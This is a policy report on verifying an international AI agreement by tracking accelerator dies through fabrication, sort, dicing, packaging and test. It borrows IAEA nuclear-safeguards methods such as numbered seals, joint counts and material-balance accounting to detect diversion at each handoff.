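# Tracking AI chips from the wafer fab through packaging and test to verify an international agreement

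## How a finished wafer becomes a working AI chip

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI systems. The buyer receives a package, which is a flat module a few centimetres across that holds one or more pieces of processor silicon, several stacks of memory and the wiring between them. A factory called a fab forms the circuits on round silicon discs called wafers, each carrying several dozen copies of the processor, known as dies. Other sites, often belonging to other companies and sometimes on another continent, test the dies, cut them apart, join them to memory and test the assembled package.

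Several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by tracking these chips. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full draft text of a treaty led by the United States and China. Such a treaty needs a trustworthy count of new accelerators. Fabs are the obvious place to count because very few can make these dies, but a fab's count ends when finished wafers leave the building, before they have been made into working chips.

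Four kinds of company share the work. A chip designer owns the design and orders the wafers. A foundry makes wafers from other firms' designs in its fabs. An outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company packages and tests dies that others made. A memory maker supplies the memory stacks. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, said in its February 2026 annual report that it uses foundries such as TSMC and Samsung for wafers, buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and hires contractors such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble, test and package its final products.

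### From the last fab step to shipment

Nvidia's Blackwell processor is a good example because the company has said which firms handle most of the steps. It named them in a film that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed at a Taiwan trade fair in May 2025 (narration transcribed in *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025*, 2025).

After hundreds of processing steps, TSMC's fab adds the last metal wiring and a protective coating, then measures small test structures in the gaps between the dies. The foundry uses these measurements to check whether the process ran correctly, but they don't show whether any particular die works. The wafers then travel in lots of up to 25, each lot in a closed plastic carrier.

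The next step is wafer sort, in which a machine lowers fine needles onto each die in turn, powers it up and runs a test program. The results form a wafer map, which records whether the die at each position passed or failed. The wafer is still whole, but the useful count is now the number of good dies on it.

Bumping puts thousands of tiny solder or copper contacts on the face of each die, across the whole wafer at once. Sort, which probes the dies to find the good ones, can come before or after bumping. The glossary of a 2026 draft listing document published by HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange, has separate entries for probing before bumping and probing after it. A wafer may therefore reach the bumping line with or without a map of its good dies.

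A grinding machine then thins the wafer from the back. A new 300 mm wafer is a little under 0.8 mm thick, and grinding can remove most of that, which is one reason to keep these accounts in items and not in grams. After thinning, a saw or laser cuts along the gaps between the dies. The wafer no longer exists as an object. In its place are dozens of loose dies, the good ones in trays or on tape and the rejects set aside as scrap. (The film's narrator puts the cutting before the testing. Some firms do test loose dies, but the main sort normally happens on the whole wafer.)

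Most AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the memory maker builds by stacking several memory dies. The packager places the good processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, which SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes as a communication layer for the chips above it. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate, which is also the order of the steps. According to Counterpoint Research, the dies and memory first go onto the interposer while it is still part of a wafer, and the assembly then goes onto a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that carries power and signals to the outside. Between these two steps, a saw cuts the interposer wafer into individual modules.

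According to the film, TSMC and two OSATs, SPIL and Amkor, do this step for Blackwell, and each interposer wafer holds 32 processor dies and 128 HBM stacks. TweakTown's *NVIDIA to send Arizona Blackwell chips back to Taiwan for final assembly* reports that one finished Blackwell chip contains two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. These figures are consistent, since 32 dies and 128 stacks are each enough for 16 packages per interposer wafer. The count changes again at this step, this time falling, because every two processor dies become one package.

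After moulding and curing, the package goes to final test. KYEC, a Taiwanese test company, runs each Blackwell package in an oven at 125 degrees Celsius for several hours to expose early failures. Packages that pass go to Foxconn and other companies, which mount them on boards and build servers.

| Step | What there is to count | Who usually does it | Who usually owns the material |
|---|---|---|---|
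| Last fab step | Lots and wafers | Foundry | Foundry, until it sells the wafer |
| Wafer sort | Wafers, and good dies on each map | Foundry, OSAT or test house | Chip designer |
| Bumping and thinning | Wafers | Foundry or OSAT | Chip designer |
| Dicing | Loose dies, good and rejected | Foundry or OSAT | Chip designer |
| Mounting on the interposer | Interposer wafers, dies, HBM stacks | Foundry or OSAT | Designer for the dies; designer or packager for the memory |
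| Attachment to the substrate | Packages | Foundry or OSAT | Designer, or packager for parts it bought |
| Final test | Working and failed packages | OSAT or test house | Chip designer |
| Shipment | Packages | OSAT or the designer's shipper | Designer, until it sells the package |

The last column describes usual commercial practice, but contracts vary. Under a turnkey contract, one supplier handles several steps and may own the material throughout. Nvidia says in its account of its manufacturing that it may buy memory and substrates itself while its suppliers buy most other raw materials, but it does not specify there when a half-finished wafer becomes its property. Ownership matters to an inspector because a packager working on someone else's dies must normally account to the owner for every die, including rejects, so the owner is often the only party with records from every site.

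The number of firms involved also varies. ASEH, the Taiwanese group that leads the outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) business, offers wafer probing, packaging and final test as one service, but some customers split the work among several firms. *The ASD2 Chip for the Upgrade of the ATLAS MDT Chamber Readout* (2026) describes a small example of such a split from outside AI, a chip for a particle detector at CERN. The project ordered 27 wafers, each 200 mm across, from the foundry GlobalFoundries and expected about 3,500 chips from each. It then ordered packaging from IMEC, which included thinning the wafers to a tenth of a millimetre, dicing them and mounting the chips in plastic packages. The project built its own automatic facility to test most of the chips.

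The first three wafers should have yielded about 10,500 chips, and the project reports about 10,000. If the other 24 wafers made up the main production run, they should have yielded 84,000, and the reported total is about 80,000. Both gaps are close to 5 per cent, which is no sign of wrongdoing because the figures are rounded and some chips fail or break along the way. But an inspector with only these totals could not tell whether the 4,000 chips missing from the main run had been scrapped or diverted.

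### What one wafer is worth

AI processor dies are far bigger than detector chips. Blackwell's two dies are each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and 800 square millimetres is a fair round figure for dies of this class. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so simple division gives 88 dies. That is too many, because rectangles do not fill a circle and the partial dies around the rim are useless. A standard approximation subtracts them, where $d$ is the wafer's diameter and $S$ the area of one die:

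$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}} = 88.4 - 23.6 \approx 65$$

Drawing the grid gives a similar count. A wafer with 3 mm of unusable rim holds between 62 and 68 dies of 26 by 31 mm, depending on where the grid is centred.

One missing wafer means about 65 missing die sites, and a missing lot of 25 wafers means about 1,600, though not all of the dies would have worked. Foundries keep their yields (the share of dies that pass) secret, but large dies fail more often than small ones because a defect is more likely to land on them. If 70 per cent pass, one wafer holds about 45 good dies, enough for 22 two-die packages like Blackwell or 45 of the older Nvidia H100, which uses a single die of about this size. Just 17 good H100 dies would exceed the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. A thief would still need memory, an interposer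 and a packaging line to use them.

### Why a count at the fab gate falls short

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for verifying limits on AI training, suggests that it may be fairly straightforward to find out how many cutting-edge AI chips the world makes by monitoring the production lines at high-end fabs. That seems right for wafers, but counting chips also requires tracking what happens after the wafers leave the fab. If a fab truthfully declares 1,000 wafers of a large AI die, with 65 sites each, a yield of 60 per cent gives 39,000 good dies and a yield of 80 per cent gives 52,000. The difference of 13,000 dies equals the output of 200 defect-free wafers, and the fab's shipping record alone cannot narrow it. The wafer maps, which record the test result for each die, can narrow it, but another company may make them.

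Custody also changes when wafers leave the fab. The fab can record that it handed a carrier of 25 wafers to a freight company, but others hold the records of how many wafers arrived, how many dies the next site cut from them and what happened to the rejects. The next site can be far away. In *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*, Nvidia celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's fab in Phoenix, Arizona. TweakTown reported that wafers from Phoenix had to go to Taiwan for packaging before anyone could use them.

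A dishonest fab could make more wafers than it declares and ship the extra ones secretly. But the extra wafers can't be used until somebody tests, cuts and packages them, and each of those steps uses machine time and materials and normally leaves a record. Downstream records might therefore help an inspector confirm an honest declaration, by showing that everything the fab shipped arrived and ended up as a package or as scrap. They might also help correct a false one, if the downstream sites handled more dies than the declared wafers could have supplied. Whether the records can do either depends partly on who keeps them. TSMC both makes the Blackwell wafers and packages many of the dies, and comparing two sets of records from one company gives weaker evidence than comparing the records of two companies with no reason to cover for each other.

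### What the treaty proposals ask for

Article VI of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement covers chip production. Monitoring would begin at fabrication, cover logic dies, HBM, testing, packaging and assembly, and follow every new chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. Production would have to stop wherever tracking is not feasible, but the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet.

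Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. They would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, and they judge that this, together with controls on transfers and on fabs, would be technically sufficient to keep new chips under supervision. They base this judgment mainly on the small number of suppliers and the option of halting production as a last resort. For the tracking, they cite earlier work that describes the chain only in outline. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes a chain of custody (an unbroken record of who held each chip) that ends in a directory of owners. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that fabs, assembly and test firms, and large users could all track chips for an international registry, with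 a physical identifier added to each chip during production.

Later proposals are similar. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would register every high-performance chip "at the point of manufacture", which for a product like Blackwell could mean any of several buildings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would also make the last holder on record responsible for a missing chip. It would back this rule with random audits of suppliers from fabs to data centres, and argues that the audits need not check every chip because a large training run needs so many. Making the last holder responsible is a sensible incentive, but it works only if both sides of each handover agree on what was transferred, which is hard to establish when one side ships wafers and the other reports dies.

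The bookkeeping between sites therefore remains largely unspecified, though two works come closest. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on nuclear inspection to list measures for cutting-edge fabs, including accountancy reports on AI chips, continuous perimeter monitoring and inspections for diversion. These would make the fab's own declaration much harder to fake. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) extends beyond the fab, but only for one component, a security processor that would sit beside each AI chip. Chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen testing facilities to catch tampered hardware, not to reconcile chip counts between sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart give chain of custody a single line, in which firms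 document the transfer and storage of components along the supply chain, and explicitly leave the details of tracking chip production to future work.

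## Finding the points where dies can leave the declared chain, and guarding them

Wafers and dies can disappear at any handover between companies, or inside a site, where the people who handle the goods often also keep the records.

Plants that handle smart-card chips have published detailed accounts of how they guard against this, because they need outside certification of their security. *Site Security Target for ASE ChungLi Lite* (Hsu, 2023) describes an ASE group packaging and test plant in Taiwan, and UTAC's *Public Site Security Target* (2025) covers a wafer-bumping plant in Singapore. Neither document concerns AI chips. According to TrustCB's *Site certification*, fabs and test facilities can get similar audits, but only if they work on products intended for a formal security evaluation.

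Both plans treat the company as honest and the thief as an intruder or a dishonest worker. A treaty inspector could not assume the company is honest, because it might itself want to divert some dies, perhaps with its government's help. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. Against such an opponent, a company's own locks and records offer much less protection than they do against an ordinary thief.

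### From the fab gate to the saw

Between the fab and the next site, a thief could take a whole carrier of 25 wafers or remove a single wafer from one. Either theft is fairly easy to notice because the receiver's count would not match the fab's dispatch note. Substitution is harder to detect, because a thief who replaces a good wafer with a scrapped one leaves the count at 25. The receiver would have to read the code on the wafer or test its dies to find out.

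Dispatch notes don't show extra wafers that the fab makes and never records. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes this practice in the ordinary chip trade. A foundry that holds a customer's layout makes more chips than the customer ordered, to the same specification, and sells the extras on the black market, where it has no obligation to test them thoroughly. Skipping the tests would be expensive for AI accelerators, though. If 70 per cent of dies work and failures are independent, only 49 per cent of untested pairs contain two good dies, so an assembler of two-die packages would waste about half of its memory and interposers. Anyone who received secret wafers would therefore want to test the dies before packaging them, so inspectors could also look for secret wafers at sites that can do this testing.

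At UTAC's plant, warehouse staff enter each delivery in a computer system, check the lots against the packing list and issue a goods received note. The wafers then go to a store called the wafer bank, where staff unpack them into factory carriers. UTAC accounts for every wafer throughout the process, a practice it calls zero balancing. This would reveal a missing wafer unless staff had reported it as broken, so an inspector should ask to see the pieces of any wafer reported broken. When the work is finished, the customer sends its own freight company to collect the wafers. Like the fab, the plant doesn't know what happens to them after they leave its loading dock.

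Dies can go missing at a company that sorts wafers even when every wafer is accounted for. The company produces the wafer map, so it could record working dies as failures. Inspectors can look for these false rejects by retesting a sample of the rejected dies.

After dicing, the dies normally stay stuck to a sheet of tape until a machine lifts off the good ones and puts them in trays. An inspector can count the gaps on the used tape and compare them with the wafer map and the trays. A dishonest site could still record good dies as cracked by the saw. If it did this rarely, its damage log would look normal, and an inspector could check the log only by examining the fragments.

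### Loose dies, rejects and samples

Good dies may wait for weeks until memory arrives or a packaging line is free. They are easy to carry. A die of 26 by 31 mm weighs about 1.5 grams even before thinning, so the 17 good H100 dies that would exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty weigh about 25 grams. ASE keeps wafers at its plant in a locked area it calls the die cage. A stock count would reveal missing dies, but not a swap of good dies for rejects, which look the same.

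Chips are sometimes stolen from storage. Free Malaysia Today's *Penang cops nab man over theft of electronic chips worth RM120,000* (2025) reports the arrest of a former warehouse worker who allegedly took eight units, each worth RM15,000 (roughly 3,500 US dollars), from an electronics company's storage and sold them at a bus stop. According to Bernama's *Penang cops nab man suspected of stealing RM120,000 in electronic chips* (2025), the company identified the man through an internal audit and camera footage, but only after the parts had gone. Neither article suggests that these were AI chips.

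Rejected dies are probably the weakest point in the chain. At a yield of 70 per cent, a wafer with 65 sites produces about 20 rejects, and 1,000 wafers produce about 20,000. Many of these dies still partly work. Designers routinely sell accelerators with some faulty sections switched off, and a die that misses the grade for one product might still be useful to a buyer who has no other source. Commercial plants already recognise part of the problem. Hsu lists rejected dies alongside good wafers among the assets that the ASE plant must protect, and the plant has a scrap room where it stores and destroys them. He also lists the risk that an untrained worker might put secure chips in the ordinary waste.

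Failed parts have reached customers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment maker Teradyne recalls customers returning devices to a previous employer. The company discovered that the devices had failed a test somewhere in the supply chain and that somebody had then picked them up and distributed them. Daniel DiMase, who runs the firm Aerocyonics, says in the same article that both overproduced parts and test rejects can leave legitimate factories and re-enter commerce. He cites estimates that counterfeit chips cause losses of 7 to 10 billion dollars a year. That figure covers the whole counterfeit trade, including copies and relabelled old parts, so it can't be used to estimate how many dies leak from packaging plants.

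*Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) warns that a dishonest foundry or test house could sell defective parts as genuine without the designer's knowledge, and that many designers "have to almost blindly trust the foundry". One proposed remedy is Secure Split Test, which keeps each chip locked until the designer has seen its test results and released it. This would make stolen rejects much less useful, but it requires new industrial practices, and manufacturers have not fully adopted it.

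Engineering samples are a smaller flow with looser records. Designers send early wafers and single dies to laboratories, partners and their own test benches, often by courier and outside the normal production system. Some of this work destroys the die, so a false claim that a laboratory used one up is hard to disprove. Nuclear plants face a similar problem with material sent for chemical analysis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, advises plant operators to weigh each sample before and after it moves to the laboratory and to update the accounts once the analysis is complete. An agreement on chips could similarly require a list of die samples by number and the return of their remains. It could also cap the number of samples per product.

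### Finished packages and returns

Packages at final test are the most attractive to steal, because a thief needs only a circuit board, power and cooling to use them. The test machine logs each package, so one that went in and never came out would leave a mismatch. But if the test house recorded a working package as failed, the package would go to the reject shelf with its memory attached, and it could then leave as scrap without causing a mismatch.

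Chips can also leave the declared chain through returns. A data centre that reports a failed accelerator normally sends it back and receives a replacement. If the "failed" unit never comes back, or if a repair shop fixes it and sells it to someone else, two working units exist where the accounts show one. The fab's and packager's records would not reveal this, because both units were correctly recorded when they left. The evidence would be in the seller's return and replacement records, matched by serial number.

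The counterfeit trade is a limited guide to state diversion because returns helped expose the commercial leaks. Basoco's employer learned of its leak when buyers complained. A government that diverted dies to a hidden data centre would not send the bad ones back for a refund, so its leak could run for years without such complaints. The known cases prove that rejects and stored parts can get past ordinary controls, but they don't show how often a determined state could do the same. Diversion also doesn't always require theft, since the TSMC-made dies that reached Huawei left through another customer's orders.

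### Seals and joint counts

A numbered seal on each wafer carrier is the cheapest safeguard. It can't stop anyone from opening the carrier, but it should make the opening visible afterwards. According to the IAEA's guidance for plant operators, a seal can fail if someone replaces it with another of the same design, removes and reapplies it, or alters what is written on it. The agency therefore recommends a unique number on each seal, a separate number on the container, and two people present whenever a seal is applied, checked or removed. Staff should lock up unused seals and destroy used ones. Lead and wax seals are unsuitable because they are easy to copy.

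An intact seal proves that nobody opened the carrier after it was sealed, but not what was inside. If a packer counts 25 wafers, removes one and then seals the carrier, the seal will still be unbroken when the carrier arrives with 24. Somebody independent has to watch both the count and the sealing.

The cost is mostly labour. Suppose that a fab ships 20,000 AI wafers a month in carriers of 25, and that the wafers travel to a sort house, then a bumping house, then the packager before dicing. That makes 800 carriers a month on each of three legs, or 28,800 sealed journeys a year. In 2021 the IAEA verified about 27,900 seals worldwide, with a core group of about 275 inspectors who also had plenty of other work. Attending every journey would therefore require a large staff of inspectors. Companies could instead handle the seals themselves. *Application or removal of safeguards seals by facility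 operators*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, considers this for nuclear shipments and describes an electronic seal that records the date and time of its removal. An inspector could later check whether the receiver opened the carrier at the declared time, but someone trustworthy would still need to have seen what went in.

Joint counts address that weakness. In the IAEA's procedure for nuclear shipments, the sender gives the receiver a list of every item by number in advance. At least two people at the receiving site check the containers, the seals and the number of items. They keep the delivery apart from other stock until they have explained every difference from the list. The person who packs the goods should not be able to record the shipment in the accounts without a second person. The agency also recommends checking containers labelled as empty, which would be sensible for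 wafer carriers because they go back to the fab for reuse.

If both companies are honest, a joint count catches theft and mistakes and requires little beyond staff time and some delay. If the same group owns both sites, the count's reliability depends on the outsider who attends it. Two sites can also pass the same material back and forth so that inspectors count it twice, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary calls borrowing. The agency counters this by inspecting both sites at the same time or close together. A foundry with several packaging plants could move trays of dies between them in the same way, so stock counts at those plants should happen on the same day.

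These checks can deter cheating even if inspectors don't see every delivery. At nuclear fuel factories, according to an IAEA guide for governments, operators declare movements of items through a secure electronic mailbox, normally every day, and hold the items for an agreed period, usually one to three working days. Inspectors make random visits at short notice and compare the items with the declaration. The operator can't know which deliveries they will check, and can't revise a declaration once the inspectors have arrived. For the fab in the example above, a three-day hold would leave about 2,000 wafers waiting at each receiving site. This would burden a business that is usually short of chips, but the delay seems tolerable in a process that already takes months.

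### Cameras, searches and resident inspectors

Cameras are useful where goods sit still or pass through a door. An older IAEA bulletin reports a total of over 1,400 cameras, which record long operations, such as refuelling a reactor, that would otherwise occupy inspectors for weeks. For the footage to count as evidence, the camera needs its own power supply and some protection against falsified video, and someone has to check that no equipment is blocking its view. Most chip plants already have cameras. UTAC stores its footage in an on-site security centre, which is adequate for catching thieves but gives the company control of the evidence. Inspectors would need their own cameras, or at least a signed copy of the video that the company could not edit.

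Foundries would object to cameras that overlooked their process equipment. Cameras in storerooms, scrap rooms and loading docks would reveal less about how the chips are made and would cover most of the places where dies can leave. Even with a perfect view, a camera can show that a tray moved but not whether the dies in it worked.

Exits are harder to guard than those at a nuclear plant, where a detector in a doorway can pick up radiation from plutonium, because silicon dies emit no radiation. Scher and Thiergart note that lost AI chips would be hard to find for a similar reason, as they have no notable physical attributes and look much like other computer hardware from a distance. Inspectors would have to rely on bag searches, X-ray machines and rules about who may enter the stores, and a guard could easily miss a 1.5-gram die. Searches should work better for finished packages, which are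 larger and contain metal.

An inspector who lives near the plant can attend counts, respond to alarms and notice odd behaviour outside the cameras' view. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each had inspectors living beside one of the other's missile plants to check what came out of the gate. But dies are much easier to hide than missiles, so watching the gate alone would achieve less at a packaging plant.

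Permanent staff are also expensive. In one case described in the IAEA's guide, inspectors had to be present for every transfer of spent fuel into dry storage. When the transfer equipment broke down, they went home or waited, sometimes for weeks. The agency replaced this arrangement with cameras, remote monitoring and unannounced visits, and reports considerable savings with no loss of effectiveness. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older practice in the chip industry, in which employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. The article calls this expensive and open to abuse.

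The same article contains one of the few public cost figures. In 2020, Erik Wood of Infineon, a German chipmaker, studied doing final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor. He concluded that this would turn a 2-dollar microcontroller into a 5-dollar one, partly because the subcontractor would demand a minimum quantity and charge more for the room and its machines. Infineon decided against it because of the cost. AI accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so even a surcharge of 300 dollars, a hundred times Wood's figure, would add only about 1 per cent to the price of a 30,000-dollar chip. Cost is therefore a weak objection to secure rooms for AI chips, and secrecy and delay are stronger ones.

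### Tracking devices

US authorities have hidden location trackers in shipments of AI hardware, but only in selected ones under investigation. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, an August 2025 Reuters report carried by The Nation Thailand, cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the shipping boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities had used trackers.

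All of this concerned finished servers from makers such as Dell and Super Micro, not wafers or loose dies. It is good evidence that officials take diversion of AI chips seriously, but it does not show that dies are diverted from packaging plants. Trackers would also work badly at earlier steps. Some were about the size of a smartphone, small enough to hide in a server crate but too large to attach to a die. A tracker on a wafer carrier would show only where the carrier went, and the wafers could travel separately.

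Tracking the vehicle is more practical. The ASE plant already offers customers a dedicated delivery truck with satellite positioning. If a truck made an unexplained stop, inspectors would know to open its carriers first. But people who expect a tracker will look for it, and one of Reuters' sources had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from servers. Bean, Blair and Pickett also write in *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* that many companies that ship nuclear material prefer not to provide live monitoring in transit because they consider it too sensitive or intrusive. Chip companies may well feel the same way.

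### Witnessed destruction of rejects

Crushing rejected dies in front of an inspector is cheap and closes the scrap route for those dies. Before the dies are crushed, inspectors should count them against the wafer map, ideally while they are still on their tape, because the fragments can't be counted. Inspectors should then take a sample for retesting, because crushing proves that the dies are gone but not that they were defective. Otherwise, a dishonest site could crush real rejects in front of inspectors while selling working dies that it had recorded as failures in an earlier batch.

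Designers will want to keep some rejects, because they and the foundry study failures to improve yields. These dies should move to the list of engineering samples, with a date by which the laboratory must return them or their remains. The rest can stay in a sealed store until the next inspection. Storing them costs little, as 20,000 dies of this size would weigh less than 30 kilograms.

### What happens when a seal is broken

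Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to protect what they call continuity of knowledge. If an unbroken and authentic record covers the period since an inspector measured something, she can rely on that measurement without repeating it. Bean and colleagues describe her confidence as highest at the moment of a check and falling afterwards. Another check raises it again, and an event such as a camera failure lowers it suddenly. If it falls below some level, she has to measure everything again.

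They express the confidence that one method gives, such as a seal, as a product:

$$C = c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_n$$

Each factor lies between 0 and 1 and covers one thing that could undermine the method, such as the time since the last check or the reliability of the equipment. Three factors of 0.9 give about 0.73, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. When several methods protect the same item, Bean and colleagues take a weighted average of their values, with a weight $w_i$ for the quality of each method:

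$$C_{\text{overall}} = \frac{\sum w_i C_i}{\sum w_i}$$

They call this a significant simplification, and it can make adding a safeguard appear to weaken protection. For example, if a seal has a value of 0.9 and a camera with a value of 0.6 is added, the average with equal weights falls to 0.75. If the two devices failed independently and either could reveal a theft, the chance of catching it would be $1 - 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.96$. The real figure is likely to be lower, because a company that controls the building might defeat both at once.

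The average also departs from the IAEA's current practice, as Bean and colleagues note in a footnote. When the agency uses two devices on one item, continuity is lost if either fails. Bean and colleagues would instead let confidence fall without dropping to zero. The strict rule is burdensome for nuclear material because measuring spent fuel again is slow and difficult. Wafers in a carrier are easy to count, so a chip inspectorate could apply the strict rule to them and recount after every fault. This would be harder after dicing and packaging, when the original wafer no longer exists and there may be nothing to recount.

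A broken seal is therefore a reason to look inside, not proof of theft. According to the IAEA's glossary, the same is true of any such anomaly, and checking the material itself finally settles the question. Under the steps the agency sets out for plant operators, staff review the operating records, the accounts and the seal log, and measure what is in the container. If that doesn't explain the break, or if something is missing, they interview the people involved. If the interviews don't resolve the matter, they take an emergency inventory, starting in the affected area and widening it if necessary, while guards control what leaves the site.

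For a wafer carrier, the procedure might look like this:

1. The receiver sets the carrier aside unopened, and the inspector compares the numbers on the seal and carrier with the dispatch note.
2. Staff from both companies open it in a cleanroom, count the wafers and read their codes.
3. A test house probes a few dies on some of the wafers to check for swaps, comparing the results with the original map.
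4. If everything agrees, the inspector records the break and applies a new seal. If not, she goes back to the last place where the seal was intact and stops further shipments on that route.

Inspectors should also record every broken seal, including those broken by accident. The IAEA warns that someone may create an irregularity on purpose, to find out how quickly staff notice or to disguise a removal. A deliberate break is easier to hide on a route where seals often break by accident.

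Inspectors sometimes lose access to a site entirely. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009 and restarted nuclear work within a few years, as Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* recounts. Outsiders have since depended on satellite pictures, seismic data and traces of radioactive particles. A packaging plant that shut out its inspectors would leave far less evidence for outsiders to detect, so it would be safest to assume that every die there, and every die that arrived afterwards, had left the declared chain.

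| Handoff | Possible loss | Record that would reveal it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers in transit | A carrier or wafer, or a good wafer swapped for scrap | Dispatch note against the receiver's count; wafer codes or tests for a swap | Numbered seals and joint counts |
| Sort or bumping house | Wafers falsely reported as broken; good dies recorded as failures | Wafer balance against the broken pieces; retest of a sample | Cameras at stores and exits; random visits |
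| Dicing | Good dies written off as saw damage | Wafer map against trays, gaps in the tape and fragments | Keeping tape and fragments for inspection |
| Stored dies | Dies taken, or swapped for rejects | Stock count; retest for a swap | Sealed trays, two-person access and exit searches |
| Rejects and scrap | Dies that still work | Wafer map against the scrap log; retest of a sample | Count, retest, then witnessed destruction |
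| Engineering samples | Dies falsely reported as used up | Designer's sample list against the laboratory's log | A cap on samples and return of remains |
| Packages at final test | Working packages recorded as failed | Test machine logs against shipments and a retest of failures | Resident inspector or random visits |
| Customer returns | Units that never come back, or leave again after repair | Return and replacement records, matched by serial number | Inspection of the returned unit before replacement |

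## Deciding who reports, what is counted and how small a loss must be caught

Seals and joint counts are useful only if there is an account to compare them with. Someone must decide which sites keep accounts, what they count, who reads the results and how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. Nuclear inspectors have worked on these questions for decades, and much of their method applies to chips.

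### The balance of one account

The basic unit of nuclear accounting is the material balance area, or accounting area. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as an area where the operator can determine the quantity in every transfer in or out, and can take a full inventory when necessary. The operator counts the stock at the start and end of a period and records everything that enters or leaves in between. The balance is then

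$$U = S_{\text{open}} + R - T - S_{\text{close}}$$

where $S_{\text{open}}$ and $S_{\text{close}}$ are the opening and closing stocks, $R$ is what the site received and $T$ is what it shipped. Nuclear inspectors call $U$ the material unaccounted for. If it is positive, something is missing. If it is negative, the site holds more than its books can explain.

A chip plant needs a common unit to count wafers and loose dies together. The simplest is the die position, so a wafer with 65 positions counts as 65. Rejected dies should stay in the closing stock. Article V of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement treats broken and defective AI chips as working ones until the inspectorate certifies their destruction, and the same rule would suit dies. A site could then reduce its stock only by shipping dies or destroying them in front of a witness.

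For a fab, $R$ has to include the wafers it makes, so if the fab leaves a wafer out of both its production and its shipments, $U$ is still zero. Only a site that receives the wafer can reveal it.

The shipper-receiver difference is the amount the sender reports minus the amount the receiver measures. In the IAEA's example, the sender lists 100 kg of uranium oxide in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, a difference of 5 kg. If a fab sends 25 wafers and the sort house receives 24, the difference is one wafer. Inspectors should check each shipment separately, because a shortage in one carrier and a surplus in another would cancel out in a monthly total. They should also keep a running sum, because differences small enough to look like clerical errors may all be shortages.

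To find these differences, the IAEA matches all reported shipments and receipts against each other. It calls this transit matching and sends each state the results twice a year, with requests for any missing information. For chips, a shipment without a receipt might mean theft or just late paperwork. A receipt without a shipment is more worrying, because it could mean a fab made wafers it never declared.

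Comparing the sender's and receiver's figures is useless if the receiver copies the sender's, because the difference will always be zero. The IAEA therefore requires a code beside each figure showing whether the site measured the material itself or accepted a measurement from elsewhere. Chip accounts need the same code. A packager might count the wafers in a carrier itself but take the number of good dies from someone else's wafer map, in which case it has checked only the wafer count.

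### Counting dies is easier than weighing uranium

Much nuclear material is powder, liquid or gas while a plant processes it, so the operator has to weigh it, analyse samples and estimate how much has stuck to the pipes. Some imbalance in the accounts is normal, and inspectors check only whether it is too large for measurement error to explain. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2 per cent of the material at uranium enrichment plants and 1 per cent at plants that separate plutonium. At a plant handling 800 kg of plutonium a year, 1 per cent is 8 kg, the amount the agency treats as possibly enough for a bomb.

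Errors of that size would make chip accounts useless. The fab in the earlier example ships 20,000 AI wafers a month with 45 good dies on each, or 10.8 million good dies a year, and 0.2 per cent of that is 21,600 dies. But wafers and dies are separate items that can be counted. For accounts of such items, the IAEA expects $U$ to be zero and investigates any other result. A chip inspectorate could do the same.

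At a plant that handles material in bulk, an operator can hide a small theft within the normal measurement error. Counting items leaves no such margin, so the operator must falsify a record or leave a dummy in place of the missing item. For chips, the likely falsehoods are a working die recorded as a reject, a scrapped wafer carrying a good wafer's number, or an AI die booked as some other product. All three leave the count correct, so inspectors should spend less effort on counting and more on checking that items match their labels.

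Scher and colleagues observe that today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amount of HBM and their matrix-multiplication circuits. At the fab, however, a die on a wafer has no HBM beside it yet. The inspectorate should therefore decide which dies to count by examining their circuit design, rather than relying on what the customer says the chip is for.

Chip plants also differ from the sites where nuclear inspectors normally rely on item counts. The IAEA reserves the term "item facility" for places where items remain intact while they are there, such as most reactors. A packaging plant cuts up items and joins them to others, so each change of form needs its own entry in the records.

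### One account per company or one per building

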